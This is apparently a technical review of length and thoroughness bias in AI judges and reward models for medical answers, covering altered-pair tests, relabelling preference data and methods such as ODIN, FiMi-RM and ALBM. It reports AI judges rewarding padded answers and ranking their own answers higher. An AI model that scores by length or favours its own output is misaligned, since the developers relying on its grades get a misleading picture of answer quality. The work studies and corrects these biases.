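An AI judge that compares two answers should also see each pair in both orders. Its instructions should stay fixed throughout the test because minor changes to a judge's prompt can alter how strictly it grades, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field.

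### Telling a taste for length from a taste for completeness

*Judging the Judges* used answers much like the padded and cut versions, though to general questions. A language model padded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The study also cut 25 thorough answers at sentence boundaries, from an average of 485 words to 182. The preference for filler in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

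| Judge | Preference for filler | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 25 of 25 |

A judge that scored only length would prefer the longer answer in both tests, while a judge that scored only content would prefer the complete answer to the cut one but would treat filler as neutral or negative. The cut answers alone can't distinguish these judges, because the longer answer is also the better one. Only Claude and GPT-4o preferred complete answers without favouring filler.

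With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the preference for filler is up to 0.28 either way. Claude's apparent preference against filler could therefore be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for it is borderline. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so a developer using a newer judge would have to repeat the test.

It is also much easier to notice that 60% of an answer is missing than that one sentence about warning signs is. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested scored each clinical note separately and did little better than chance when a single fact was missing. Ordinary agreement figures can hide this weakness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which one AI judge had an agreement of 0.89 with human annotators on whether medical answers had missing content. If 89% of the answers were complete, a judge could reach a figure that high by marking every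 answer complete. Altered pairs prevent this because half the answers have something missing by design.

Neither test in *Judging the Judges* adds accurate but unnecessary content to an answer, so a judge could pass both and still score answer A higher with five more diagnoses and an MRI.

### Altered pairs with clinical answers

Farrow and colleagues come closest to testing this kind of content in medicine. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, and a second model inserted one error into a copy of each answer. An AI judge then scored both versions against the benchmark's rubric.

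Three of their 13 error types resemble versions in the proposed test: omission, an additional diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support, and over-triage, which means urging immediate care for a minor problem. Their example of over-triage is sending someone with a tension headache after a bad night's sleep to the emergency department for a possible stroke. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the pairs. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

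The rubrics often gave both versions the same score. They worked best when a criterion checked a specific fact and less well for additions the rubric's writers had not anticipated. Farrow and colleagues also cite RubricRobustness, which found that HealthBench scores changed sharply when a sentence was negated but far less when irrelevant text was added. However, their error types don't include padding or needless tests, and they tested rubric scores, not a reward model trained on preferences.

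Other medical tests leave similar gaps. *DongYuan* (2026) checked an AI judge for digestive disorders by comparing paraphrased expert answers with copies that contained altered medical facts. The judge scored the altered copies 38% lower, though none of the copies contained true but unnecessary content.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested redundancy in *MedPRMBench*, but in step-by-step medical reasoning instead of finished answers. They inserted errors into 6,500 chains of reasoning and asked language models to mark each step as right or wrong. The score balances detecting bad steps against accepting good ones. Leading models averaged 64.5% on chains with a redundant step, their lowest score for any of the 14 error types, compared with 69.5% on chains with a narrowed differential and 72.9% on chains with a missing safety check. Many chains contained several errors, so these figures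 only roughly indicate how hard each type was to detect.

### Longer answers and higher ranks in medicine

Ansari and colleagues mainly tested whether medical AI judges favour their own answers, but they also measured how the judges respond to length in unaltered answers. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered the 620 questions from doctors that Feng and colleagues used. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight.

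An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and gained 0.59 points in rubric score. These estimates compare answers to the same question rated by the same judge, and they adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. In a second dataset of 200 simulated consultations, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 places after two turns of conversation and 3.00 after six.

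This is an association because nobody lengthened an answer and scored it again. A model may write more when it has more useful things to say. Three of the five criteria reward citing sources, making claims checkable and covering the whole question, which all take words, so even a fair judge could show the same pattern. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could come from added detail, unnecessary verbosity or both. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so there was no clinical standard for telling added detail from verbosity.

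*The Unreliable Judges*, a 2026 comparison of 71 human experts with six AI judges, gives stronger evidence that length itself raises AI scores. When the researchers paired answers with the wrong questions, the AI judges still scored long answers highly, but not short ones. Completeness can't explain this, since the answers no longer addressed the questions. The experts' scores didn't correlate with length. A developer can easily run the same check by attaching answer B to a question about knee pain.

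When a developer builds altered pairs, a model from a different company than the judge's should write the padding. If the judge's own model writes it, the padded copy may gain points for its familiar style. In the self-preference results, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answers, and the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.94 places.

### Judging with and without a rubric

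Length bias may disappear when the judge is told exactly what a good answer contains. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) gave AI judges the official marking guidance for 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Within each question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote about 230 characters per answer and averaged 0.875 out of 1, while the other wrote about 520 and averaged 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges were rewarding the points an answer covered, and that answers covering more points also happened to be longer.

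The equal averages don't fully rule out length bias. If the family with shorter answers wrote better ones, a bonus for length could have raised the other family's average to match. Scoring padded copies of the same answers would settle this. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) ran such a test on 50 questions, using judges with a detailed rubric. Added verbosity barely changed the scores, while factual errors lowered them sharply.

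General criteria seem to help much less than a detailed marking guide. *Judging the Judges* tested one set of instructions that asked judges to reason step by step and apply five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. The judges also saw each pair in both orders. With this setup, the preference for filler rose in four of the five judges, and GPT-4o's went from −0.04 to +0.28. Ansari and colleagues also gave their judges only general criteria. When they removed these for 100 questions, the judges made the same choice as before in 91.5% of pairs.

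Having the right answer available probably matters most. Lin found that removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer too, the judges' reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Lin does not report whether longer answers then gained an advantage.

An open clinical question has no official answer unless clinicians write one for the case. Even then, Lin's result only partly carries over. The exam guidance sets out what earns marks, and a model gains nothing by adding material outside it. About three-quarters of HealthBench's rubric criteria are presence-based, as Mahmoud and colleagues found, so a longer clinical answer has many more chances to earn points. A judge without length bias might also ignore excess content and score answer A the same with or without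 the needless MRI.

The score will fall only if the rubric has a criterion that counts the MRI as excess. Farrow and colleagues tested rubrics on pairs of correct and false medical answers. On the hardest pairs, removing the criteria that checked particular facts lowered the paired AUROC from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%. They also found that writing criteria for known errors helped judges catch those errors, but the criteria flagged some of the original answers too. A developer should therefore run any new "no needless tests" criterion on unaltered answers and count the false alarms.

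### What Med-RewardBench measures

A high score on a medical benchmark for reward models is not evidence that a model will pass these tests. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,026 questions about medical images, each with two AI-written answers. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six dimensions, and the benchmark measures how often a reward model or AI judge makes the same choices. Of the 32 models tested, OpenAI's o1 had the highest agreement, at 69%. The specialised medical models mostly scored around 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

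None of the six dimensions directly measures excess content:

| Dimension | How it might treat excess content |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Could penalise a needless test, since the guidelines ask whether a recommended scan fits clinical practice |
| Relevance | Could penalise diagnoses that have little to do with the question |
| Comprehensiveness | Could reward a longer differential, since the guidelines mark down an answer with only one diagnosis |
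| Creativity | Could reward extra diagnoses that look insightful |
| Responsiveness | Could favour a direct answer with a clear recommendation |
| Overall | Depends on how the doctor weighs the other five |

The instructions tell both the doctors and the AI judges not to let length influence them. That may not be enough for the AI judges, since *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges that handle images strongly favour the wordier of two answers with the same meaning. One of the benchmark's examples asks what an eye scan shows about the retina's condition. The shorter answer says it shows abnormal blood vessels, while the longer one says it shows blood vessels and explains what they do. GPT-4o chose the longer answer and praised it for covering possible abnormalities, which that answer never mentions.

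The benchmark's pairs are also ordinary answers from different models, so the better answer may differ from the other in accuracy, length and style at once. If the doctors prefer longer differentials, a judge that shares this preference will score higher, because the doctors' choices are the standard. A developer could add altered pairs to the benchmark to test whether a judge favors longer differentials.

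## Correcting the preference data

A developer who finds that the labels reward length or unneeded tests can correct the preference data before training. The options are to balance the pairs by length, add altered pairs with known labels, recheck doubtful votes, or collect new votes with better instructions. These options take very different amounts of clinician time.

| Correction | Clinician time | Main drawback |
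|---|---|---|
| Balance 1,000 pairs by length | None | Discards votes, some of them sound |
| Add 1,000 altered pairs | About 40 hours | An edit can change more than intended |
| Recheck 200 doubtful votes | About 17 hours | Leaves the other votes as they were |
| Collect three new votes on each of 1,000 pairs | About 250 hours | Cost |

These rough estimates allow five minutes to read two answers of the typical length on MedArena. For the altered pairs, they assume 200 cases with five pairs each, ten minutes to list a case's required and excess items, and 30 seconds to confirm each of the 800 edits that change clinical content.

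### Balancing pairs by length

The strictest approach keeps only pairs whose answers are about equally long, which can discard more than half the data. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports length differences in MultiPref, a general preference dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. In 58.7% of the judgements, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won 73% of those. Strict matching would discard all of these judgements.

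Balancing the wins between longer and shorter answers discards fewer judgements. Of those 587 judgements, the longer answer won about 429 and the shorter one 158. Randomly dropping 271 of the longer answer's wins leaves 158 on each side and keeps 729 judgements overall. Weighting each of the longer answer's wins by 0.37 has the same effect on average without discarding any. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) refines this by sorting pairs into buckets by length difference and balancing within each bucket. Narrower buckets remove more of the bias but hold fewer pairs.

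When Singhal and colleagues balanced preference data on technical answers from Stack Exchange, the reward model relied less on length, and the AI trained with it wrote shorter answers that did better in comparisons. On synthetic conversations, however, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length after balancing. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a length penalty during training.

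The bigger problem with medical labels is that random dropping discards votes regardless of why the longer answer won. Some of those votes will have favoured the longer answer because it told the patient when to seek urgent care. A developer with scores from the rating form can avoid this by balancing only the pairs whose answers have equal omission points. Balancing by length also does little about thoroughness bias, because clinicians may still favour the answer with more tests when both answers are the same length. The developer can balance the pairs with equal omission points by excess points rather than length.

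### Two ways to build altered pairs

Altered pairs can train a reward model as well as test it. Kim and colleagues started with 699,000 preference pairs from seven general sources and kept those in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They sampled 50,000 of these and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites changed the length and kept the content, while others kept the length and changed the content, for example by substituting facts or replacing a detail with a sentence that adds no information. This produced about 945,000 altered pairs.

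If a reward model scores the longer of two answers higher, but scores the shorter one higher once the longer one has been cut to the same length, length probably decided the first result. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as biased when more than half of such length changes reversed the model's preference, which happened in 47% of pairs. For each biased pair, they added training examples in which the shorter answer is preferred to the cut version of the longer one, and others in which the full longer answer is preferred to a version of the same length with altered content. The final training set had 412,286 pairs.

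Some of these labels are doubtful. The original label favoured L, and the new label preferring S to the shortened L rests only on the reward model's reversed choice, which nobody confirmed. If L was better because it listed the warning signs, and the shortened version kept them, the new label is wrong. The altered-content version isn't always worse either, since one of the prompts asks for relevant examples. Kim and colleagues filtered the edits with a classifier, which passed about 99% of them, but they had trained it on the same edits, labelled by the kind of prompt that produced them.

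The table shows how often the reward model picked the right answer before and after full retraining on the altered pairs. The first row uses pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter answer, and the other rows use pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. Random guessing would score 50% on each row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is much shorter | 24.9% | 49.3% |
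| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |

The corrected model no longer picks the longer answer by default, but it is close to guessing on every test, and a model that scored answers at random would show no length bias either. The scores must carry some useful information, because language models trained with the two corrected reward models wrote answers about half as long and beat Llama 2 in 31% and 33% of comparisons decided by an AI judge, up from 28%. The original reward model was also weak, averaging 48.6% on RewardBench, so the experiment can't show how much the method would weaken a good one.

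*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* labeled its data more safely. It took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. That label should remain correct because a rejected answer should still lose after it becomes wordier, vaguer or more flattering. For some features, the study also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data realistic. It then fine-tuned existing reward models and tested them on 100 pairs per feature.

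| Feature | Altered training pairs | Change in preference for the altered answer (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Flattery | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. RewardBench scores barely changed, and training against verbosity, vagueness and jargon together lowered them by about 0.9%. The reward models chose the wordier answer less often, but their agreement with people did not clearly improve. Human judgments may be a poor standard here, because only three lay raters judged each verbosity pair, and the published agreement rate implies that only about one in six verdicts was unanimous.

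The result for vagueness is more relevant to long differentials. The rewriting prompt specifies an overview that sounds comprehensive by touching on many aspects without explaining any of them, much like a list of 14 diagnoses. Agreement with people also improved more for vagueness than for the other four features. It is unknown whether the method would work as well for accurate but unneeded tests, because none of the five features covers them.

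### Altered pairs for the headache case

In medicine, the labels for altered pairs can come from the standard that clinicians set for each case: an answer gets worse when it gains an excess item or loses a required one. For the 32-year-old with a tension-type headache, the training pairs could look like this:

| Preferred | Rejected | Does a clinician need to confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | A with 100 words of repetition | No, spot checks are enough |
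| Answer A | A plus an MRI scan | Yes |
| Answer A | A with five more diagnoses in place of some explanation, at the same length | Yes |
| Answer A | A with filler in place of the signs that need urgent care | Yes |
| For a 72-year-old: A plus giant cell arteritis and its blood test | Answer A | Yes |

The last pair is there to stop the reward model from learning that fewer tests are always better. If altered answers with an added test always lost, the model could learn to mark down any mention of a test, regardless of the patient. For the same reason, the set needs many pairs in which the longer answer wins.

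Padding raises a similar problem. If the padded copy always loses, the reward model may learn to penalise length, as some of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested seem to have done. The developer can label some of these pairs as ties instead. With P as the predicted chance that A wins, the training loss for a tie is

−½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P)

This is lowest when P is 50%, so training pushes the two scores together.

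A clinician should confirm any edit that adds, removes or replaces clinical content. Shortened answers also need checking, even when the language model was instructed to preserve the meaning. If the model shortens "sudden severe headache" to "headache", a warning sign becomes a symptom the patient already has. The clinician doesn't have to reread the whole answer if the software highlights the changed words.

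The editing model can also leave traces of its style in the answers it rewrites. In the training pairs for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected answer, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used rewritten versions of both answers in its test pairs so that these traces would largely cancel out. A developer can do the same in training. The training cases should also differ from the test cases, because otherwise a good test result may only mean that the reward model has memorized the edits.

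### When short reference answers always win

Preference data can also teach a medical AI to write answers that are too short. Expert votes are expensive, so developers of medical models that read images often label the reference answer from an existing dataset as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Reference answers tend to be short, while the model's are longer and more explanatory, so in most pairs the preferred answer is the shorter one.

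In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested DPO training on these pairs in large vision-language models (LVLMs). After training, the model's answers shrank to about the length of the references. The model got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve to match.

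In one example, the question was whether a chest X-ray showed preserved costophrenic angles, the corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The original model correctly said yes and explained that this makes fluid around the lungs less likely. After DPO, the model answered "No".

*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a related problem in written reports, where differences in important findings occur alongside differences in wording that don't matter clinically. When two reports differ in both, DPO can't isolate the difference that made one better.

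Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues avoid length differences between the preferred and rejected answers by building both from a single answer the model gave. If that answer is wrong, a language model corrects only the wrong words. The corrected version becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. If the answer is right, it becomes the preferred one, and the language model inserts a plausible error into a copy, which becomes the rejected one. For X-ray reports, the prompt allows changes to at most two or three words per sentence. Length and style therefore stay nearly constant, and the main difference to learn from is the medical content.

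They compared three kinds of pairs with the same training method on two sets of questions about medical images:

| Training pairs | SLAKE accuracy | VQA-RAD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short reference against the model's answer | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both in the style of the reference | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both in the style of the model's answer | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Both matched versions beat the mismatched one. Which style worked better depended on the dataset, with the short style doing better on VQA-RAD, where answers are brief. On SLAKE's open-ended questions, training on mismatched pairs barely changed accuracy (47.8%, against 47.5% before training), while training on pairs in the model's own style raised it to 55.4%. The experiments covered only radiology, and the method depends on the editing model finding the error correctly.

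A text-only reward model could have the same problem. Suppose clinicians write 120-word answers and the developer always prefers them to the AI's 420-word ones. The reward model could learn to favor short answers, and then give a high score to a version of answer A without the urgent warning signs. Pairs built from the medical AI's own answers prevent this and also resemble the text the reward model will score. But if the AI always lists 14 diagnoses, the developer has to add shortened versions so that the reward model's training data includes good brief answers.

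### Flipping votes that conflict with safety ratings

Relabelling changes the preference votes but keeps the original answers. In the MOOVE data, Elhassan and colleagues flip a vote if the clinician who cast it scored the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This takes no further clinician time once the ratings exist.

The rule also changes very little. Such conflicts occur on harmlessness in 4.0% of votes and on accuracy in 2.1%, so the rule flips at most about 6% of votes. The two answers tied on harmlessness in 42% of votes and on accuracy in 37%, and the rule cannot flip a vote when both scores are tied. If the longer answer originally won 60% of all votes and 60% of those the rule flips, flipping 6% of the votes would lower its share only to 58.8%.

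A clinician may prefer answer B to answer A but give both the same scores, because B's statements are true and a needless blood panel rarely does direct harm. In that case, the vote for B stands. If a second clinician has provided omission and excess totals for both answers, the developer can extend the rule to these ties. When the omission points are equal, the answer with fewer excess points wins. If the excess points are also equal, the developer can label the pair a tie.

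The rule can also make a label worse. Suppose the preferred answer scores +2 for accuracy and +1 for harmlessness, while the other scores 0 and +2. The rule flips the vote to the second answer because it scored higher on one criterion, even though it is much less accurate. A one-point gap may also be noise, especially for accuracy, on which MOOVE's clinicians agreed less than on harmlessness. It would be safer to flip a vote only when the preferred answer scored −1 or lower on one criterion and the other answer scored above −1 on both.

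Elhassan and colleagues recalculated a ranking of AI models using the flipped votes, and several models changed places. They did not train a reward model on the flipped votes, so the effect on training is unknown.

### Rechecking votes and collecting new ones

Where no ratings exist, a second clinician can reread the doubtful pairs. Rechecking only votes for longer answers that recommend more tests would bias the data toward shorter answers. Suppose the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 votes and 10% of the votes on each side were slips. Correcting the 60 slips among its wins lowers its total to 540. Correcting the 40 slips among its losses as well raises it to 580, the right figure. The developer should therefore recheck votes for shorter answers at the same rate, or at least recheck a random sample large enough to estimate how many are wrong.

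An AI judge could recheck votes more cheaply, but it may reintroduce the bias the developer is trying to remove. Three of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* favoured padded answers. An AI judge is safer for a narrower job, such as checking whether a padded copy adds any new facts.

Collecting new votes is the slowest way to correct the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* allowed lay raters three to four minutes per judgement, and medical answers can take longer to read. At five minutes per vote, three votes on each of 1,000 pairs would take 250 hours. At the 55 seconds that MedArena's clinicians typically spent, they would take 46 hours, but many of the votes would be based on skimming. Under better instructions, clinicians would mark omissions and excess content against the standard for the case before choosing, and could declare a tie.

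At five minutes a pair, a clinician can label about 60 pairs in five hours. The best pairs to label are answers from the medical AI that are similar in length but recommend different tests, because balancing by length can't correct the labels on these pairs and MOOVE's rule will often leave them unchanged.

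## Correcting the reward model

A reward model can still be biased after careful work on its preference data, and developers who start from a downloaded reward model never see its training pairs. In both cases, developers can correct the reward model itself or only its scores.

Corrections range from simple subtraction to editing the numbers inside the network. Six studies tested them on general chat, web questions and school mathematics. None used clinicians' preferences, so the results may not carry over to medical answers.

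### Subtracting a length term

The simplest correction deducts points for length after the reward model has scored an answer:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

In the headache example, the reward model added 0.2 per 100 words. Setting α to the same amount lowers answer A from 1.24 to 1.00 and answer B from 1.54 to 0.70. A now leads by 0.30 and wins 57% of comparisons, as B did before the correction.

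With a real reward model, nobody knows the right α in advance. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a common fixed choice, 0.001 per character. At about six characters per word, that is 0.6 per 100 words, three times too much for the headache example. A would lead B by 1.50 and win 82% of comparisons, and on another question a good 420-word answer would lose just as heavily. Reward models also score on different scales, so one α cannot suit them all. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank AI systems, the fixed penalty had no effect on one reward model's ranking and made another's worse.

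Their alternative estimates the length term from the reward model's own scores. They take a batch of scored answers and fit a smooth curve of reward against length. At each point, the curve depends mainly on answers of similar length. The correction then subtracts the part of the lead that the curve predicts from length alone:

corrected lead of A over B = (r(A) − r(B)) − (curve at A's length − curve at B's length)

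Huang and colleagues tested this on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a general benchmark. The curve lowered the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty lowered it only to 0.21. Using the curve on top of the fixed penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 percentage points. Four models lost accuracy, none by more than about a point.

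They also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. Compared with training on uncorrected scores, this raised length-adjusted win rates by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model, without making the answers longer. The method needs no new labels, and fitting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

The curve measures bias only if longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. It could easily fail in medical data, where some answers are longer because they include the warning signs. Subtracting the curve would then remove part of the value of those signs as if it were bias.

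### Separate outputs for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, moved the correction into training. Their reward model has two outputs, Q for quality and L for length, and training fits the sum of the two to the preference labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Q(A) + L(A) − Q(B) − L(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same Bradley-Terry formula as before. Training also minimises a second quantity, which separates the two outputs:

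|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when L is perfectly correlated with length and Q has no linear relation to it. Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal, so that they use different features of the answer. After training, the developer discards L and uses Q as the reward.

Correction reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01 on OpenAssistant, a general chat dataset. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the corrected model could no longer gain accuracy by favoring longer answers, which people had preferred in 66% of the test pairs. Where people had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

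Eight students in the study also compared answers from chat models trained with each reward, at similar average lengths. They preferred the answers from models trained with Q to those from models trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. ODIN has since become a standard baseline for newer methods.

### Fitting a curve during training

ODIN's training removes only a straight-line relation between length and quality. The FiMi-RM method of Zhao and colleagues removes a curved one. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small second network, f, then sees nothing but each answer's length and learns to predict the reward from it, by maximising

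|correlation of r with f(length)|

The reward model then resumes training on the preference labels, with this same correlation added to its loss as a penalty. The two networks train alternately for eight steps each, so f is repeatedly updated to detect any length effect that remains.

In the general chat data, the fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, with a slight dip in some cases. A constant deduction per word would therefore correct short answers too little and long ones too much. If the headache reward model had a curve like this, answers A and B would both lie on the flat part and receive almost the same bonus. Deducting 0.2 per 100 words would then lower B's score by 0.60 more than A's, even though B's extra length had earned it almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues plotted the curve only up to about 300 tokens, and a typical MedArena answer is over three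 times that length, so a medical developer would have to fit a new curve.

Zhao and colleagues compared several corrections on the same data. The table shows the results for a reward model built on Gemma2-9B. The last column gives the average length of the answers the reward model picked as the best of eight.

| Correction | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter | Tokens |
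|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 179 |
| Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 158 |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 168 |
| FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 123 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM lowered overall accuracy from 70.1% to 69.8% and reduced the average length of the selected responses from 148 tokens to 125. Responses selected using ODIN were shorter still, averaging 115 tokens.

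FiMi-RM is about equally accurate whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer, partly because its accuracy fell by 12 points on pairs where they preferred the longer one. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model has only stopped using length as a shortcut. That is plausible for chat, but developers working with medical data should check that the corrected model still prefers longer answers when people chose them for their safety advice.

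### Letting the question decide how much length counts

Subtraction, ODIN and FiMi-RM all try to remove the effect of length from every question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this is a mistake, because people want a long answer to some questions and a short one to others. Their method, ALBM, keeps separate quality and length outputs but adds a weight, w, that depends only on the question:

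reward = Q(answer) + w(question) × L(answer)

Ideally, w would be close to zero for a question about the usual dose of a painkiller and larger for a request to explain several treatment options.

On the WebGPT questions, ALBM lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.51 to −0.02 and raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.2%. ODIN lowered accuracy to 57.9%, and balancing the training pairs by length lowered it to 59.1%. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with ALBM wrote answers 13% shorter than those of the model trained with the uncorrected reward. An AI judge preferred the ALBM model's answer in 37% of comparisons and the other model's in 28%, and the rest were ties.

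The accuracy gain was inconsistent. With two other base models, ALBM was slightly less accurate than using no correction (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%), though still more accurate than ODIN. It also lost accuracy on technical questions from Stack Exchange but gained about two points on conversations from the Anthropic collection.

A bigger concern for medicine is that the reward model learns w from the same preference labels as everything else. Bu and colleagues class a question as "length-sensitive" if the longer of its two answers won. If clinicians habitually choose the longer differential for a headache, ALBM can learn that headache questions call for long answers, so the labels need to be corrected first.

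### Training on explicit length instructions

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, first tested whether the question affects which answer a reward model ranks higher. They replaced every question in a chat test set with the words "empty prompt". Six reward models still ranked the same answer higher in 88% to 92% of pairs.

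Their correction makes the question matter by pairing a single answer with two versions of it. Suppose x is the headache question and a clinician has preferred answer A to answer B. The method adds two training comparisons:

- A, at 120 words, should score higher as a reply to x than as a reply to x with the instruction "80 words or less", which it breaks.
- B, at 420 words, should score higher as a reply to x with the instruction "500 words or less", which it obeys, than as a reply to x alone.

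The training loss for these comparisons is

−ln σ(r(x, A) − r(x with "80 words or less", A)) − λ ln σ(r(x with "500 words or less", B) − r(x, B))

where λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. Because the answer is identical on both sides of each comparison, only the length instruction can account for the label. Cai and colleagues reason that a reward model that learns to recognise length as a stated requirement is less likely to mistake it for quality. Both kinds of comparison are necessary. With either one alone, accuracy fell back to roughly the level of the uncorrected model.

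For a fair test, GPT-4o rewrote each pair twice, making the preferred answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. The correction raised accuracy on these pairs from 59.3% to 73.1% for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 55.6% to 72.4% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ODIN reached 67.6% and 60.9%, respectively. A small chat model trained with the corrected Qwen reward wrote answers 54% shorter than one trained with the uncorrected reward, and its win rate against the starting model was 49%, compared with 40%.

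These gains are large, but the method uses roughly twice as many training pairs. It would suit a medical product with a fixed length limit, such as patient messages of up to 150 words. It helps less when no length is specified, as with most questions from patients.

### Removing a length direction from the activations

A developer can also correct a finished reward model from the inside. Just before it outputs a score, the network represents the answer as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a vector h. Fein and colleagues collected these vectors for correct solutions to school maths problems, each in a concise and a verbose version. Subtracting the average concise vector from the average verbose one gives a direction, p, that separates the two. After scaling p to length 1, they remove the part of h that lies along it:

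h′ = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then scores h′ instead of h, with its weights unchanged.

The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The incorrect solution was always about as long as the concise correct one, so a model without length bias would do equally well whether the correct solution was concise or longer.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
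|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% came almost entirely from length, and without the length direction it did slightly worse than guessing. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Removing the direction cut the gap between the two forms from 25 points to 6 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 7.5 points to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, which covers a wider range of tasks, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

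For the newer models, the correction removes a penalty on verbosity, so it is not a way to get shorter answers. On RewardBench2, it raised the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores and answer length from 0.37 to 0.44.

Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-64 selection on general chat, using a direction computed from chat answers. The relevant measure is the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question, and removing the direction reduced its average strength from 0.10 to 0.04. They also applied the curve of Huang and colleagues to the same answers. It reduced the correlation across all questions from 0.32 to 0.04, but the correlation within each question was 0.12, slightly worse than with no correction. One reward model went from mildly favouring longer answers to clearly favouring shorter ones. Some questions get longer answers than others, and a pooled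 curve can't separate that from bias. On maths, best-of-64 accuracy was 62.1% without correction, 62.8% with the direction removed and 61.2% with the pooled curve.

### A terse list and a complicated case

All of these methods use length to identify what to remove, so they can miss excess content that takes few words. For example, answer D to the headache question lists 14 diagnoses and six tests in 60 words and explains none of them. Its assumed quality is 0.4.

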